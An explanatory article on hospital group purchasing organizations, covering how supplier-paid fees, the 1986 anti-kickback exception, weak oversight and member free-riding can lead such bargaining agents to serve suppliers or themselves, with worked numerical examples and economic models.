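# Group purchasing organizations and the capture of agents that bargain for many people

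## What is a bargaining agent for many people, and what does capture mean?

A bargaining agent is an organization, person or AI system that negotiates terms for many others, its members. Hospitals, insurers, farmers and workers use such agents because a seller or an employer will often give a large group terms that it refuses to a single buyer or worker. But the agent may come to serve the other party in the negotiation, or itself, without the members noticing. American hospitals have long experience with both the benefit and the risk. Nearly all of them buy through group purchasing organizations (GPOs), which negotiate supply contracts under which member hospitals may then buy.

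### One hospital and its syringes

A hospital that buys 200,000 syringes a year on its own might pay ten cents apiece, or $20,000 in total (round numbers, for illustration). Before it can order, its staff must work out what the nurses need, write a request for bids, test the samples and settle terms. *The Impact of Group Purchasing Organizations on Healthcare-Product Supply Chains* (Hu, Schwarz and Uhan, 2011) cites an estimate that this work costs a hospital $3,116 per contract when it deals directly with the manufacturer and $1,749 when it goes through a GPO. The difference of $1,367 is almost 7 percent of the $20,000 order, not counting any reduction in the price of the syringes.

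Those figures deserve some suspicion because they come from case studies by Novation, itself a GPO, and Hu and colleagues say that nobody can confirm them independently. They add that even the industry's critics accept that such savings exist, so the doubt is about their size. The trade outlet Cardiovascular Business reported a national estimate of $1.8 billion in staff savings from shared contracting, but the GPOs' own trade association helped to fund the study behind it.

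Pooling lets hospitals do the contracting work once instead of many times, and it also lets them order in larger volumes. Manufacturers commonly charge less per unit on larger orders, so fifty hospitals of this size ordering ten million syringes together can get a price that none of them could get alone.

The remaining gain is the power to send all the business to one seller. Suppose two firms make similar syringes, and half the hospitals lean toward each brand. If the hospitals buy separately, each firm can keep its price up, since a small cut would win over only the few hospitals that hardly care about the brand. If the group announces that the whole order will go to one firm, the loser sells them nothing, so both firms have reason to cut their bids. *Buyer groups as strategic commitments* (Dana, 2012) showed that even a small group whose members have different tastes can intensify price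 competition this way.

This power seems to matter more than size. Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, found that large drugstores got a modest discount on wholesale antibiotics where suppliers competed and none where the supplier was a monopolist. Hospitals got substantially better prices than drugstores. Ellison and Snyder attribute this to hospitals' greater ability to make suppliers compete, since a hospital can restrict which drugs it buys. Where only one firm makes a product, pooling may achieve nothing. Burns and Briggs (2020), in *Hospital purchasing alliances*, note that such drugs typically never reach a GPO's contracts, because the manufacturer doesn't need to offer a discount.

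Theory supports this. *On the unprofitability of buyer groups when sellers compete* (2019) shows that the gain from pooling disappears when the group cannot commit to one seller. Pooling then has no effect if sellers' costs are concave (each extra unit costs no more to make than the last), and it leaves the buyers worse off in total if costs are strictly convex (each extra unit costs more). But Chen and Li (2013) found that an exclusive commitment, while it helps buyers when the competing products are of similar quality, may hurt them when one product is much better.

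GPOs use the full version of this power selectively. For *Group Purchasing Organizations* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, questioned the five largest GPOs. All five said that most of their contracts were with two or more vendors for the same product, and one said that sole-source contracts, those with a single vendor, accounted for about 18 percent of its members' spending. A milder form of the power is common. For example, a vendor might offer a bigger discount to hospitals that buy at least 80 percent of a group of products from it.

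A hospital deciding whether to join cares about price and contracting cost together. In the model that Hu and colleagues built, a hospital needing *q* units compares two totals:

- buying alone: *p* × *q* + *f*<sub>M</sub>
- buying through the group: *p*<sub>G</sub> × *q* + *f*<sub>G</sub>

Here *p* and *p*<sub>G</sub> are the two unit prices, and *f*<sub>M</sub> and *f*<sub>G</sub> are the fixed costs of contracting, with any membership fee included in *f*<sub>G</sub>. Buying through the group is cheaper when (*p*<sub>G</sub> − *p*) × *q* is less than *f*<sub>M</sub> − *f*<sub>G</sub>. With the figures above and no membership fee, the group's syringes could cost two-thirds of a cent more apiece and the small hospital would still save money. A hospital that needed ten million syringes would lose money by using the group if the price gap exceeded about a hundredth of a cent.

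A higher price through the group therefore does not prove that the agent is working against its members, since some of them may be better off anyway. An agent could also keep most of the saving for itself without giving the small hospital a reason to leave, so a member's decision to stay does not prove that the agent is loyal.

### Why many members watch an agent badly

Sellers will pay to influence the decision about who supplies ten million syringes. Economists call the hospital a principal and the GPO its agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent has its own interests and usually knows more about its actions than the principal does. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define the relationship as a contract under which one or more principals engage an agent for a service that involves "delegating some decision making authority". They divide its cost into three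 parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good behavior (which they call bonding), and the loss that remains after both. For the syringes, these would be the cost of auditing the group's contracts, the cost to the group of providing a guarantee, and whatever fraction of a cent the hospital still overpays. Jensen and Meckling wrote about company managers and shareholders, but they named cooperatives and unions among the other places where the problem arises. On their account, some remaining loss is normal because removing all of it would cost more than it saved.

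The problem gets worse with many principals. Suppose a GPO has 2,000 members, and its contracts cost them $10 million a year more than they should. The average hospital loses $5,000. An audit that would expose the excess cost $100,000. The audit is worth a hundred times its price to the members together, but it would cost an average member acting alone twenty times what that member would get back. In general, with *n* equal members, a total loss *L* and an audit cost *C*, the members together gain from an audit whenever *L* exceeds *C*, but no single member will pay for one unless *L*/*n* exceeds *C*.

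Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models legislators who oversee a government agency. Two principals each decide whether to buy an audit, which has some chance of revealing how much of the agency's cost is beyond its control. Both see the result, whoever paid. Over a range of audit costs, they buy fewer audits than would be best for them jointly, even though both want the same thing from the agency. Better audit tools can leave the two jointly worse off, because each gains more from the other's audit and so has more reason to wait for it. Over other ranges, the amount of oversight is right. A legislator who catches waste may also earn publicity that makes the effort worthwhile, but a hospital purchasing manager can expect little publicity.

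Principals monitor their agent more when they can coordinate, perhaps too much. *Monitoring a Common Agent* (2005), which studies several financiers of one privately informed agent, finds very little monitoring when the financiers cannot coordinate or verify each other's checks, and excessive monitoring when they can. Monitoring is also more likely when members differ in size. In the example above, a hospital system with 2 percent of the group's purchases loses $200,000 a year and would pay for the audit by itself. The small members then benefit from the audit without paying for it, at least until the agent offers the large member a better deal of its own.

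Members also want different things. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) used the term "common agency" for cases in which one agent acts for several parties whose preferences typically conflict. Burns (2023), in *Dark Territory*, an article that defends GPOs, recounts that small local groups agreed on products fairly easily, but regional and then national groups found it increasingly hard to write contracts that every member wanted. They responded with regional affiliates, tiers of terms and help with custom contracts. Preferences also conflict within hospitals. Purchasing managers told Burns and Briggs that their physicians tended to dislike sole-source contracts for items, such as implants, that physicians prefer to choose themselves. Because every contract disappoints someone, an agent can use these conflicts to excuse a bad one.

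The deals an agent did not make are the hardest for members to see. A hospital knows the contract price of its syringes, but it does not know about every bid the agent turned down, still less about bids that sellers never made because they expected to lose. Secrecy adds to this problem, though Burns points out that keeping GPO contracts confidential is meant to encourage manufacturers to discount and to make it harder for them to collude. Confidentiality also makes the agent hard to check, even for the authorities. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, told GAO that a lack of data had hampered their investigations of complaints about GPOs.

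This limits what satisfaction surveys can show. Burns cites hospitals' high satisfaction, along with GPOs' adversarial relations with suppliers, as evidence that GPOs are faithful agents. In the two surveys that Burns and Briggs compare, purchasing managers rated their main national GPO 4.06 out of 5 in 2004 and 4.02 in 2014. The American Hospital Association funded that research, and the 2014 sample came from the GPOs' own membership rolls. A larger problem would remain even in a perfect survey, because managers can rate the service and the price but not an offer they never saw.

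### Capture and the ways an agent drifts

An agent is captured when its choices persistently favor a counterparty or itself at its members' expense. One bad contract is not enough to show capture, because it may be a mistake. A group that picks a more expensive syringe because nurses injure themselves less often with it is not captured, since that choice serves its members.

An agent may begin to favor the other side because that side pays it. The simplest case is a kickback, in which a seller pays a buyer's agent to steer business its way. Suppliers also openly pay GPOs an administrative fee, usually a percentage of what members buy. This fee would be illegal in the US without a special exception, and GAO sees an "inherent conflict" in an agent that bargains for low prices while relying on a share of them for income.

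An agent's managers can self-deal without a counterparty. They can overpay themselves, keep money that belongs to the members, award contracts to firms they have a stake in, or expand the organization because they enjoy running a large one.

An agent can also favor some members over others. This isn't capture in the strict sense, because the benefit stays within the membership, but some members still lose. For example, a hospital system that has standardized its supplies easily qualifies for the discount for buying 80 percent from one vendor, while a small hospital with three surgeons who prefer different vendors may not. The discount can be fair if concentrated orders cost less to fill. It becomes drift when the agent sets the terms to keep large members from leaving and recovers the cost from small members, who have no such option.

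Each kind of drift leaves different evidence. A payment from a supplier appears in both the supplier's books and the agent's, so an investigator has two chances to find it. Self-dealing appears in the agent's accounts. Favoritism becomes visible only when members compare their terms, which a confidentiality clause may forbid.

### Exit and voice

Members can discipline their agent in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. They can leave, or they can stay and complain, vote or demand an explanation.

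Exit from a GPO can be partial, because a hospital can usually buy some products through the group and others on its own. The hospitals that Burns and Briggs surveyed sent 71 percent of their supply spending through national GPOs in 2004 and 55 percent in 2014. In 2014 they sent another 15 percent through regional and local groups and spent the remaining 30 percent on their own. Many of the regional and local groups were affiliates of the national GPOs, which still handled 62 percent of spending when those affiliates are counted.

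Members can discipline an agent by leaving only if they have a better alternative. The number of large national GPOs fell from seven to five between the two surveys, and all five told GAO that they got most of their funding from supplier fees. A hospital that left one of them over the fees would have found the same practice at the others. Exit can also remove the members best able to monitor the agent. Burns and Briggs found that 111 of the survey's respondents reported no national GPO. Of these, 39 percent were large nonprofit hospitals with teaching affiliations, compared with 18 percent of the other respondents, which suggests that big, well-staffed hospitals are more likely to do their own contracting.

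Voice takes several forms in a GPO. Committees of doctors, nurses and pharmacists from member hospitals advise on contracts, and 38 percent of the hospitals in the 2014 survey were shareholders in their main national GPO. Their purchasing managers were lukewarm about members' control over the GPO's direction, rating it 3.42 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for its price discounts. As with auditing, a member who studies the accounts and complains at the annual meeting carries the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone.

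### Five kinds of agent

Hospital GPOs negotiate the contracts under which hospitals buy their supplies, from cotton balls to pacemakers. The five biggest reported a purchasing volume of $130.7 billion in fiscal 2012, according to GAO.

Pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) negotiate drug prices and run drug coverage for insurers and employers. Che (2025), in *Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?*, describes a trade-off in which their size gives them power against drugmakers with monopolies but may also weaken their incentive to act in consumers' interest.

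A cooperative is a business owned by its members, such as farmers who sell their milk together or shopkeepers who buy their stock together. The members can vote out its directors. Many early GPOs were cooperatives.

A union bargains with an employer over pay and conditions. Its members elect its officers, but a worker who dislikes the contract often cannot escape it without changing jobs.

An AI buying agent is an AI system that recommends, negotiates or buys on a user's behalf. Its members are its users, who may number in the millions and generally have never met. The company that runs the agent decides how it works and who pays for it.

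## How did hospital buying groups come to be paid by suppliers?

According to the GPOs' trade association, the Hospital Bureau of New York set up the first American GPO in 1910. By the 1980s there were more than 100. A GPO can cover its costs by charging its members, and two still reported in 2011 that their customers funded them. The large GPOs instead rely on administrative fees paid by suppliers. These fees violated federal law until 1986.

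### The exception of 1986

In 1972 Congress passed the Anti-Kickback Statute to protect federal health programs such as Medicare, which insures older and disabled people. The statute forbids knowingly offering, paying, soliciting or receiving anything of value to induce the purchase of goods or services that such a program may pay for. If a syringe maker pays a percentage of its sales to the agent who put its syringes on the hospitals' list, that payment comes close to a clear violation.

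Courts read the statute broadly. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, described the leading case, *United States v. Greber*, in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Fraud and Abuse OIG Anti-Kickback Provisions* (1989). A diagnostic company billed Medicare for heart monitoring and sent 40 percent of the money to the physicians who had referred the patients. The defendant argued that the physicians earned these payments by explaining the test results. The court held that the payments broke the law if even one purpose was to induce referrals. On that reading, a GPO could not defend its fee by showing that the money also paid for useful contracting work.

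Congress made an exception for GPOs in 1986. According to GAO, a House committee reasoned that GPOs could lower health costs by getting volume discounts for hospitals, and that neither GPOs nor their suppliers should risk prosecution over the fees. Hospitals were under financial pressure because Medicare had recently begun to pay them amounts set in advance. In *Health Policy Statement Number Seven and Marketplace Competition*, a 2003 submission to the antitrust agencies, Everard, a supply-chain consultant and critic of GPOs, argued that the promise of savings had crowded out any debate about whether a buyer's agent should take money from sellers. He probably overstates this, because the legislative history shows that Congress worried about excessive fees, particularly those above 3 percent.

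### What the 1991 rule requires

Congress left the details to the inspector general, who proposed a rule in 1989 and completed it in 1991. A GPO qualifies for the safe harbor if it meets two conditions:

- It has a written agreement with each member. The agreement either says that suppliers will pay fees of 3 percent of the purchase price or less, or states the amount (or the maximum) that each supplier will pay.
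- It tells each member in writing, at least once a year, how much it received from each supplier on that member's purchases. It must give the same information to the health secretary on request.

The 3 percent figure only determines how specific the agreement must be about fees, though it is often mistaken for a cap. On the $20,000 syringe order from the earlier example, a GPO could collect up to $600 under a general statement that fees are 3 percent or less. It could also collect $2,000 if the agreement named that amount or a higher maximum.

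The proposed rule was stricter and required every agreement to specify what the GPO would receive. Several commenters objected that this would be burdensome and expensive. In the final rule, the HHS Office of Inspector General required specific figures only for fees above 3 percent. It also agreed that a GPO need not tell a member about fees from suppliers that sell nothing to that member. A hospital can therefore learn what its GPO earned from the syringe maker it uses, but it has no right under the rule to learn what a rival maker pays. Without both figures, it can't tell whether the GPO had a financial reason to prefer one maker to the other.

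The inspector general was stricter about who counts as a group. A nursing home chain had asked laboratories for "GPO fees" in return for business from its own homes. The inspector general answered that a chain of wholly owned homes is a single buyer, so such a fee looked like an illegal inducement. A large chain that wanted fee income under this exception therefore had to include outsiders in its group. Everard points out that two hospital chains, HCA and Tenet, already had enough volume to get excellent prices, yet each formed a GPO that took in other hospitals. The exception gave the chains a reason to act as agents for others, but Everard goes too far in calling fee revenue the only logical explanation, because adding outside hospitals also adds volume.

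### The antitrust safety zone

The safe harbor protects GPOs only from the kickback law. Hospitals that compete with each other and buy together may also face an antitrust suit. In 1996 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published guidance that described a "safety zone" for joint purchasing. They would generally not challenge an arrangement that met two tests, which GAO summarized in a 2012 report on oversight:

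- The group's purchases make up less than 35 percent of all sales of the product in the relevant market.
- The products bought through the group cost each member less than 20 percent of its total revenue.

The 35 percent test protects suppliers from a group powerful enough to push prices below the competitive level. The 20 percent test protects the hospitals' customers from competing hospitals that share so many of their costs that they can easily coordinate their own prices. Neither test covers fees or whether the agent serves its members.

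The agencies kept the power to challenge any conduct that reduced competition, even inside the zone, though Everard argued that the zone put GPOs practically out of reach of antitrust law. In 2007 the Department of Justice sued one GPO, which bought temporary nursing services for Arizona hospitals, alleging that it had pushed nurses' wages below competitive levels. The group had arguably gone too far in serving its member hospitals, at the nurses' expense. It settled the case.

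The safety zone ended in 2023. The Department of Justice withdrew the guidance on February 3 because it considered it outdated, according to the American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. The FTC withdrew it that July by a vote of 3 to 0 and said it would judge health care cases one by one under general antitrust principles. The withdrawals did not make joint purchasing illegal, but GPOs lost an advance assurance they had relied on for a quarter of a century.

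### Scandal and self-regulation

In 2002 the New York Times investigated the two largest GPOs, Premier and Novation, and their financial ties to suppliers. A Senate antitrust subcommittee held a hearing that April, for which GAO prepared a pilot study suggesting that large groups did not always get hospitals lower prices. The GPOs responded quickly. By July 2003, GAO could report that several had adopted or revised codes of conduct. Everard recounts that the two largest also signed contracts with many small suppliers right after the hearings. He dismisses these as "courtesy contracts", because the dominant suppliers kept theirs and nobody showed that much business had moved. (Small suppliers' complaints about exclusion also led to lawsuits.)

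After another Senate hearing in 2004, nine GPOs, including the five largest, set up their own ethics body, the Healthcare Group Purchasing Industry Initiative. Its *20th Annual Report to the Public* (2026) sets out the rules. Each member must have a written code of conduct, train its staff in it and commit to open purchasing free of conflicts of interest. It must also share its practices with the other members and answer a public questionnaire every year. Employees who can influence purchasing may not hold shares in the suppliers concerned.

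A former congressman and a former senator lead the Initiative, and a law firm runs it. A committee of executives from the GPOs holds the power to suspend a member. GAO found in 2012 that the Initiative had never revoked a membership.

In 2010 the Initiative added a grievance process for suppliers. A supplier that loses a contract and is unhappy with the GPO's own review can take the case to an outside reviewer from the American Arbitration Association. If the reviewer finds that the GPO broke its own procedures and so denied the supplier a contract, the Initiative's documents let the GPO choose whether to seek new bids, award the supplier a contract or refer the finding to its council of members. The reviewer's decision does not bind the GPO, though the Initiative may expel a GPO that ignores its principles.

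Four years later, no supplier had filed a formal complaint. The Initiative's representatives told GAO that suppliers probably did not know about the process, and a representative of small device makers had said the same in an earlier interview. Suppliers may also have feared offending a GPO that controls access to thousands of hospitals, although GAO does not report this. The lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of good conduct. Only suppliers can use the process, so it does not help a hospital that suspects its GPO of accepting a worse deal in exchange for a higher fee.

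### Where the money went in 2012

GAO questioned five GPOs for its 2014 report: Premier, Novation, MedAssets, HealthTrust and Amerinet. Suppliers paid them $2.3 billion in fees in fiscal 2012, or about 1.8 percent of the GPOs' $130.7 billion of purchases. The GPOs passed on $1.6 billion, about 70 percent of the fees, to their customers and owners.

The same steps for a $20,000 syringe order look like this:

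1. The hospital pays the syringe maker $20,000.
2. The maker pays the GPO a fee. All five GPOs said that 3 percent was the most frequent rate, which would be $600 here.
3. The GPO distributes part of the fee to its customers and owners. At the overall rate of 70 percent, that would be $420.
4. The GPO keeps the remaining $180 for its running costs, for other services or for investments in other companies.

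The GPOs' average fee was below 3 percent. Weighted by purchasing volume, it was around 1 to 2 percent at each of the five. Distributors often pay less than 1 percent, which lowers the average, so the average for manufacturers alone is probably higher.

The share of fees that GPOs passed on ranged from 37.6 percent at one GPO to a reported 100 percent at another. At the lower rate, the $420 would become about $226. The GPO that reported 100 percent gave the money to its founding owners, who then paid its operating expenses out of it. Its figure is therefore not comparable with the others, and the overall 70 percent somewhat overstates what customers and owners had left after paying for the service.

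The $420 also does not necessarily go to the hospital that bought the syringes. Everard describes GPOs in which hospitals that own shares get a larger part of the fees than ordinary members. GAO's figure combines customers and owners, so it does not show what an ordinary member received.

Administrative fees from suppliers brought in about 92 percent of the GPOs' revenue on average, and at least 83 percent at each GPO. Fees from members brought in 3.3 percent. The rest came from outside investments, licensing and minor sources such as conference fees. The GPOs therefore depended on suppliers far more than on their member hospitals for the money to pay their staff.

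The highest fees came from private-label programs, in which a supplier pays a GPO for the right to sell products under the GPO's brand name. Two of the five GPOs ran such programs, and their top fees were 9.9 and 11.12 percent, including administrative and license fees. At the other three, no fee exceeded 3 percent. A supplier of five generic drugs paid the 11.12 percent fee, which would be $2,224 on a $20,000 order.

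The maker of a brand-name drug agreed to pay a higher fee, 9.9 percent, because the GPO's customers would order the drug in advance. The hospitals made the commitment, but the supplier paid the GPO for it. How much the hospitals gained depends on the price they got and how much of the fee the GPO returned to them, and GAO gives neither figure.

Four of the five GPOs spent part of their fees on services besides purchasing, such as equipment repair and data that let a hospital compare itself with others. GPO representatives told GAO that hospitals increasingly ask for such services. Everard replies that few hospitals would buy them with their own money, and that a hospital should be able to decline them and take a larger refund. Both claims could be true, since a hospital may well ask for a service that appears free.

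GAO found that the five GPOs' fee income had grown by 20 percent since 2008, after adjusting for inflation. Fee percentages had stayed about the same, and the GPOs attributed the growth to more purchasing and more products under contract. GAO also asked for older figures, but two of the five said they no longer had records from before 2008, so GAO's data are too incomplete to trace how fees changed after the 1991 rule.

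### Who checks the disclosures

Hospitals get a statement of fees every year. The government can request the same information but seldom has. The inspector general decided in 1989 not to require GPOs to submit their disclosures routinely. In 2012 officials told GAO that the inspector general's office had not regularly requested them since 2004, because it had little money for collecting information outside specific investigations and audits. They added that the disclosures might not be enough to show whether a GPO had broken the law.

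Enforcement was also rare. After a referral from the inspector general, a federal prosecutor opened a criminal inquiry into one GPO in 2003 and closed it in 2007. Private citizens brought two lawsuits on the government's behalf that accused GPOs of taking illegal kickbacks, but the Department of Justice declined to join either. The inspector general did not penalize any GPO between 2004 and GAO's 2012 report.

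This record could mean that GPOs obeyed the rules or that nobody looked closely. More fundamentally, GAO notes that officials who enforce the law cannot address whether the fees give GPOs a reason to accept higher prices, because the law permits the fees. A GPO that discloses everything and takes 3 percent from every supplier complies fully even if it bargains badly.

The hospitals' own accounts have received more scrutiny. Hospitals must subtract the money they get from GPOs when they report their costs to Medicare, which uses those reports in setting its rates. In one 2005 audit, the inspector general found that 21 GPO customers had subtracted only $200 million of the $255 million they had received. A second audit that year found that six of the seven hospital systems examined had reported properly. When hospitals fail to report this money, their supplies look more expensive than they were,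 and Medicare may pay too much. Hospitals can thus benefit from a fee arrangement that costs taxpayers money, which may be one reason few have campaigned against it. In 2014 the health department agreed to add checks on hospitals' income from GPOs to its audits.

### How things stand in 2026

The exception remains in force, and 3 percent is still the threshold. The Initiative reported in February 2026 that most of its twelve members earn fees below 3 percent. A small number charge more in what it calls unique situations, usually for additional administrative services. It also found that every member had met its ethical obligations and little evidence that the fees caused harm. These findings rest mainly on the members' own answers to questionnaires and interviews, and the Initiative acknowledges that its survey does not measure savings in detail. GAO's dollar totals, now fourteen years old,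 also came from the GPOs themselves, but they at least let a reader trace the payments.

Some suppliers want the government to scrutinize GPOs more closely. AdvaMed (2023), a trade association of medical device makers, asked the inspector general to issue a special fraud alert about group purchasing entities. The GPOs answer that any major change to the safe harbor would disrupt the industry and raise costs. They also distance themselves from the "GPOs" that pharmacy benefit managers have created, mostly abroad, to collect drug rebates. The Initiative says those bodies do not meet its transparency standards.

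There are other ways to pay for group purchasing. GAO described a subsidiary of one large GPO that charged hospitals $50,000 a year for an online system for comparing prices and negotiating directly with suppliers. In its first year, 600 hospitals used the system. Some GPOs objected that this did not prove subscriptions could support the whole industry, and GAO agreed to present it only as an example.

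The industry has also become more concentrated. Novation became part of Vizient in 2015, and Vizient later took over the purchasing businesses of MedAssets and Amerinet. Three of the five GPOs that GAO questioned now belong to Vizient. Congress has been questioning Vizient, Premier and HealthTrust, which are generally considered the three largest GPOs.

Its questions are now mostly about the safety and supply of drugs. In October 2025 the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2025) asked the three companies whether they bought drugs from foreign factories that were under import bans but had received exemptions to prevent shortages. It asked how long American stocks of common generic drugs would last if China stopped exporting them or their ingredients. It also asked whether hospitals would pay more per unit for a stable supply, and how much more. The letters were friendly in tone and credited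 GPOs with letting small providers get the same prices as large ones.

The Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) wrote to the companies again in May 2026, with answers due by June 15. It asked what share of their drugs hospitals buy outside the GPO, whether the companies test drugs themselves, and how they inform hospitals when regulators find a serious violation at a factory. The last question concerns what an agent tells its members about the products it chose for them. The committee did not ask about administrative fees in either set of letters.

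## When does a supplier-paid fee work against the members?

A fee of 1 or 2 percent would cost members little if the agent would sign the same contracts without it. But the agent may accept a higher price, or pick a more expensive supplier, because it earns more that way. Simple arithmetic shows when this can happen, but economists who have modeled such fees disagree about the harm.

### A percentage of a lower price

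A GPO's fee income from one contract is

*R* = *t* × *p* × *Q*

where *t* is the fee rate, *p* the price per unit and *Q* the number of units that members buy under the contract. If the GPO passes on a fixed share of its fees, the part it keeps rises and falls with *R*.

Suppose members buy 1,000 boxes of surgical gloves at $100 a box, and the supplier pays the GPO a 3 percent fee, or $3,000. If the GPO bargains the price down to $90 and members buy the same number of boxes, they save $10,000 and the GPO loses $300 in fees. To collect $3,000 again, it needs members to buy about 1,111 boxes, or 11.1 percent more. Cutting the price by a fraction *d* raises the GPO's fee income only if volume grows by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The true threshold is a little higher, because hard bargaining takes staff time.

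The extra volume has to come from purchases that hospitals now make on their own or through another GPO, since hospitals do not use more gloves when the price falls. There is some room for this. If national GPOs handled 55 percent of glove purchases, as they did of all supply spending in the 2014 survey, their share would have to rise to about 61 percent.

Competition between GPOs can make the volume bought through a GPO rise much more when it negotiates a lower price. Suppose two GPOs each collect a 3 percent fee and have members who buy 1,000 boxes at $100, so each GPO earns $3,000. One then gets the price down to $90. If every hospital moves to the cheaper contract, that GPO's members buy 2,000 boxes and it collects $5,400. The other GPO collects nothing, so it also has a strong reason to bargain. But if only 5 percent of the rival's volume moves, the first GPO collects $2,835, which is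 less than the $3,000 it earned before.

Several things keep hospitals from switching GPOs. Hu and colleagues report that GPOs typically seek new bids for a contract only every three to five years. They cite a survey in which 41 percent of hospitals and other providers belonged to more than one GPO, but bought mostly through one and used the other for a few specific contracts. They also cite membership fees of $300,000 to $600,000 for a small hospital system built around a teaching hospital. If such a system saved $10,000 a year on gloves through a second GPO, it would need at least 30 savings of that size to cover the membership fee in its first year. Many hospitals presumably pay far less, since the big GPOs get so little of their revenue from members. A hospital that switches may also lose volume discounts and have to train its staff on new products.

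GPOs can also compete for members without lowering prices. In *Price Coherence*, Edelman and Wright discuss markets where a buyer pays the same price whether it buys directly or through an intermediary. Buyers then choose the intermediary with the best rebates or service and ignore its fees, because the seller pays them. This competition can leave people worse off overall. The argument applies only partly to hospitals, because they find different prices in different places. But a GPO that attracts members with data services funded by supplier fees competes in a similar way.

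### What real estate agents do with their own homes

Real estate agents also earn a percentage of the price, and they sometimes sell their own homes. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared those sales with sales that agents handled for clients. After controlling for observable features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

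The arithmetic makes this plausible. On a $300,000 house, 3.7 percent is $11,100. An agent who personally earns 1.5 percent of a client's sale (an illustrative figure) would get $166.50 of that for showing the house for another week and a half. An agent selling their own house would keep nearly all of the $11,100.

But the price finding is now in doubt. *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018) found a similar premium of 3 to 4 percent in Phoenix and Atlanta with conventional data, but the premium faded once the analysis controlled for the text describing each home. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that earlier studies mistook differences between the homes for the effect of agents' better information. Agents may own nicer homes. However,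 they may also write better descriptions of their own homes, in which case controlling for the text could hide some of the extra effort that Levitt and Syverson were trying to detect.

Even if the original finding holds, a GPO has different incentives from a real estate agent. The agent earns more when a client's house sells for more, so the commission encourages the agent to get the client a higher price, though too weakly. A GPO works for buyers, but its percentage fee also rewards higher prices, and only the volume it gains from a lower price can offset that.

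### Two suppliers with different fees

The conflict can be sharper when the agent chooses between suppliers. Suppose two suppliers sell equally good gloves. Supplier A bids $100 a box with a 3 percent fee, and supplier B bids $98 with a 1 percent fee. The GPO passes on 70 percent of its fees, about the overall rate GAO found.

| Per box | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $98.00 |
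| Fee to the GPO | $3.00 | $0.98 |
| Members' share of the fee | $2.10 | $0.69 |
| Members' net price | $97.90 | $97.31 |
| GPO's share of the fee | $0.90 | $0.29 |
| Supplier's income after the fee | $97.00 | $97.02 |

The GPO keeps 61 cents more by choosing supplier A, even though members would pay 59 cents less with supplier B.

After paying the fee, A is left with two cents less than B, so it is willing to sell for slightly less. But A offers its discount to the agent, whereas B offers most of its discount to the members. If the GPO passed on the whole fee, members would pay $97.00 with A and would be right to prefer it. They do better with A only if the GPO passes on more than 99 percent of the fee, while the GPO does better with A as long as it keeps any of it.

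With *s* as the share of fees that the GPO passes on, their interests conflict when both of these hold:

- The GPO earns more from A: *t*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>A</sub> > *t*<sub>B</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>
- Members pay more with A: *p*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *s* × *t*<sub>A</sub>) > *p*<sub>B</sub> × (1 − *s* × *t*<sub>B</sub>)

If the GPO cares only about fee income per box, B cannot win the contract by cutting its price, because every cut shrinks the GPO's fee. At $90 a box, the GPO would keep 27 cents. B can compete better by raising its price to $100 and its fee to 3 percent. It would then receive $97.00, almost the same as before, and members would pay $97.90 whichever supplier won. The suppliers would still be competing, but over how much the GPO earns, and members would have lost the cheaper offer.

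Competition between GPOs protects members less here than in the earlier example. If both suppliers paid 3 percent, the GPO would keep 90 cents a box with A and 88 cents with B, so B would need to bring in only 2 percent more volume to make up the difference. With the unequal fees, B would need to bring in about three times the volume. Most of the conflict in this example comes from the difference between the two fee rates, and only a little from the fee being a percentage. The federal rule allows suppliers to pay different rates.

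Evidence from American home sales suggests that agents respond to such differences. The seller's side commonly offers the buyer's agent a commission. In *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage*, Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2017) studied 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered buyers' agents a lower commission were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to sell. Barwick and colleagues attribute this to buyers' agents steering clients away from those homes, rather than to differences between sellers or less effort by the sellers' own agents. Home buyers can find such listings without help, but hospitals can seldom find losing bids that way.

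### A model in which the fee does no harm

Hu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the fee does not change what members pay in total. *GPOs Decrease Costs for Hospitals and Other Healthcare Providers*, a 2011 Inside HSCA post from the GPOs' trade association, presented their result as independent proof that the fees have "no impact on overall provider purchasing costs". Purdue University, not the industry, funded the research.

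The model has one manufacturer, one GPO and a number of hospitals, each of which needs a fixed quantity of one product. An outside seller offers the same product to anyone at a fixed price, *p*<sub>out</sub>. The order of moves is:

1. The manufacturer and the GPO settle the fee. Hu and colleagues do not model this negotiation and treat a higher fee as a sign of a more powerful GPO.
2. The manufacturer announces its quantity discounts, which are open to the GPO and to each hospital.
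3. The GPO sets the price that its members will pay, with the aim of maximizing its own profit.
4. Each hospital buys from whichever source costs it least.

A hospital that needs *q* units makes the earlier comparison between buying through the GPO, for *p*<sub>G</sub> × *q* + *f*<sub>G</sub>, and buying alone. It now has two ways to buy alone: from the manufacturer, for *p*(*q*) × *q* + *f*<sub>M</sub>, or from the outside seller, for *p*<sub>out</sub> × *q* + *f*<sub>M</sub>. Here *p*(*q*) is the manufacturer's price for an order of *q* units, and *f*<sub>G</sub> and *f*<sub>M</sub> are again the fixed costs of contracting. To keep a hospital, the GPO can charge no more than the price at which the hospital would do equally well elsewhere. With two hospitals, it ends up charging

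*p*<sub>G</sub> = *p*<sub>out</sub> + (*f*<sub>M</sub> − *f*<sub>G</sub>)/*q*<sub>2</sub>

where *q*<sub>2</sub> is what the larger hospital needs. The fee appears nowhere in this formula.

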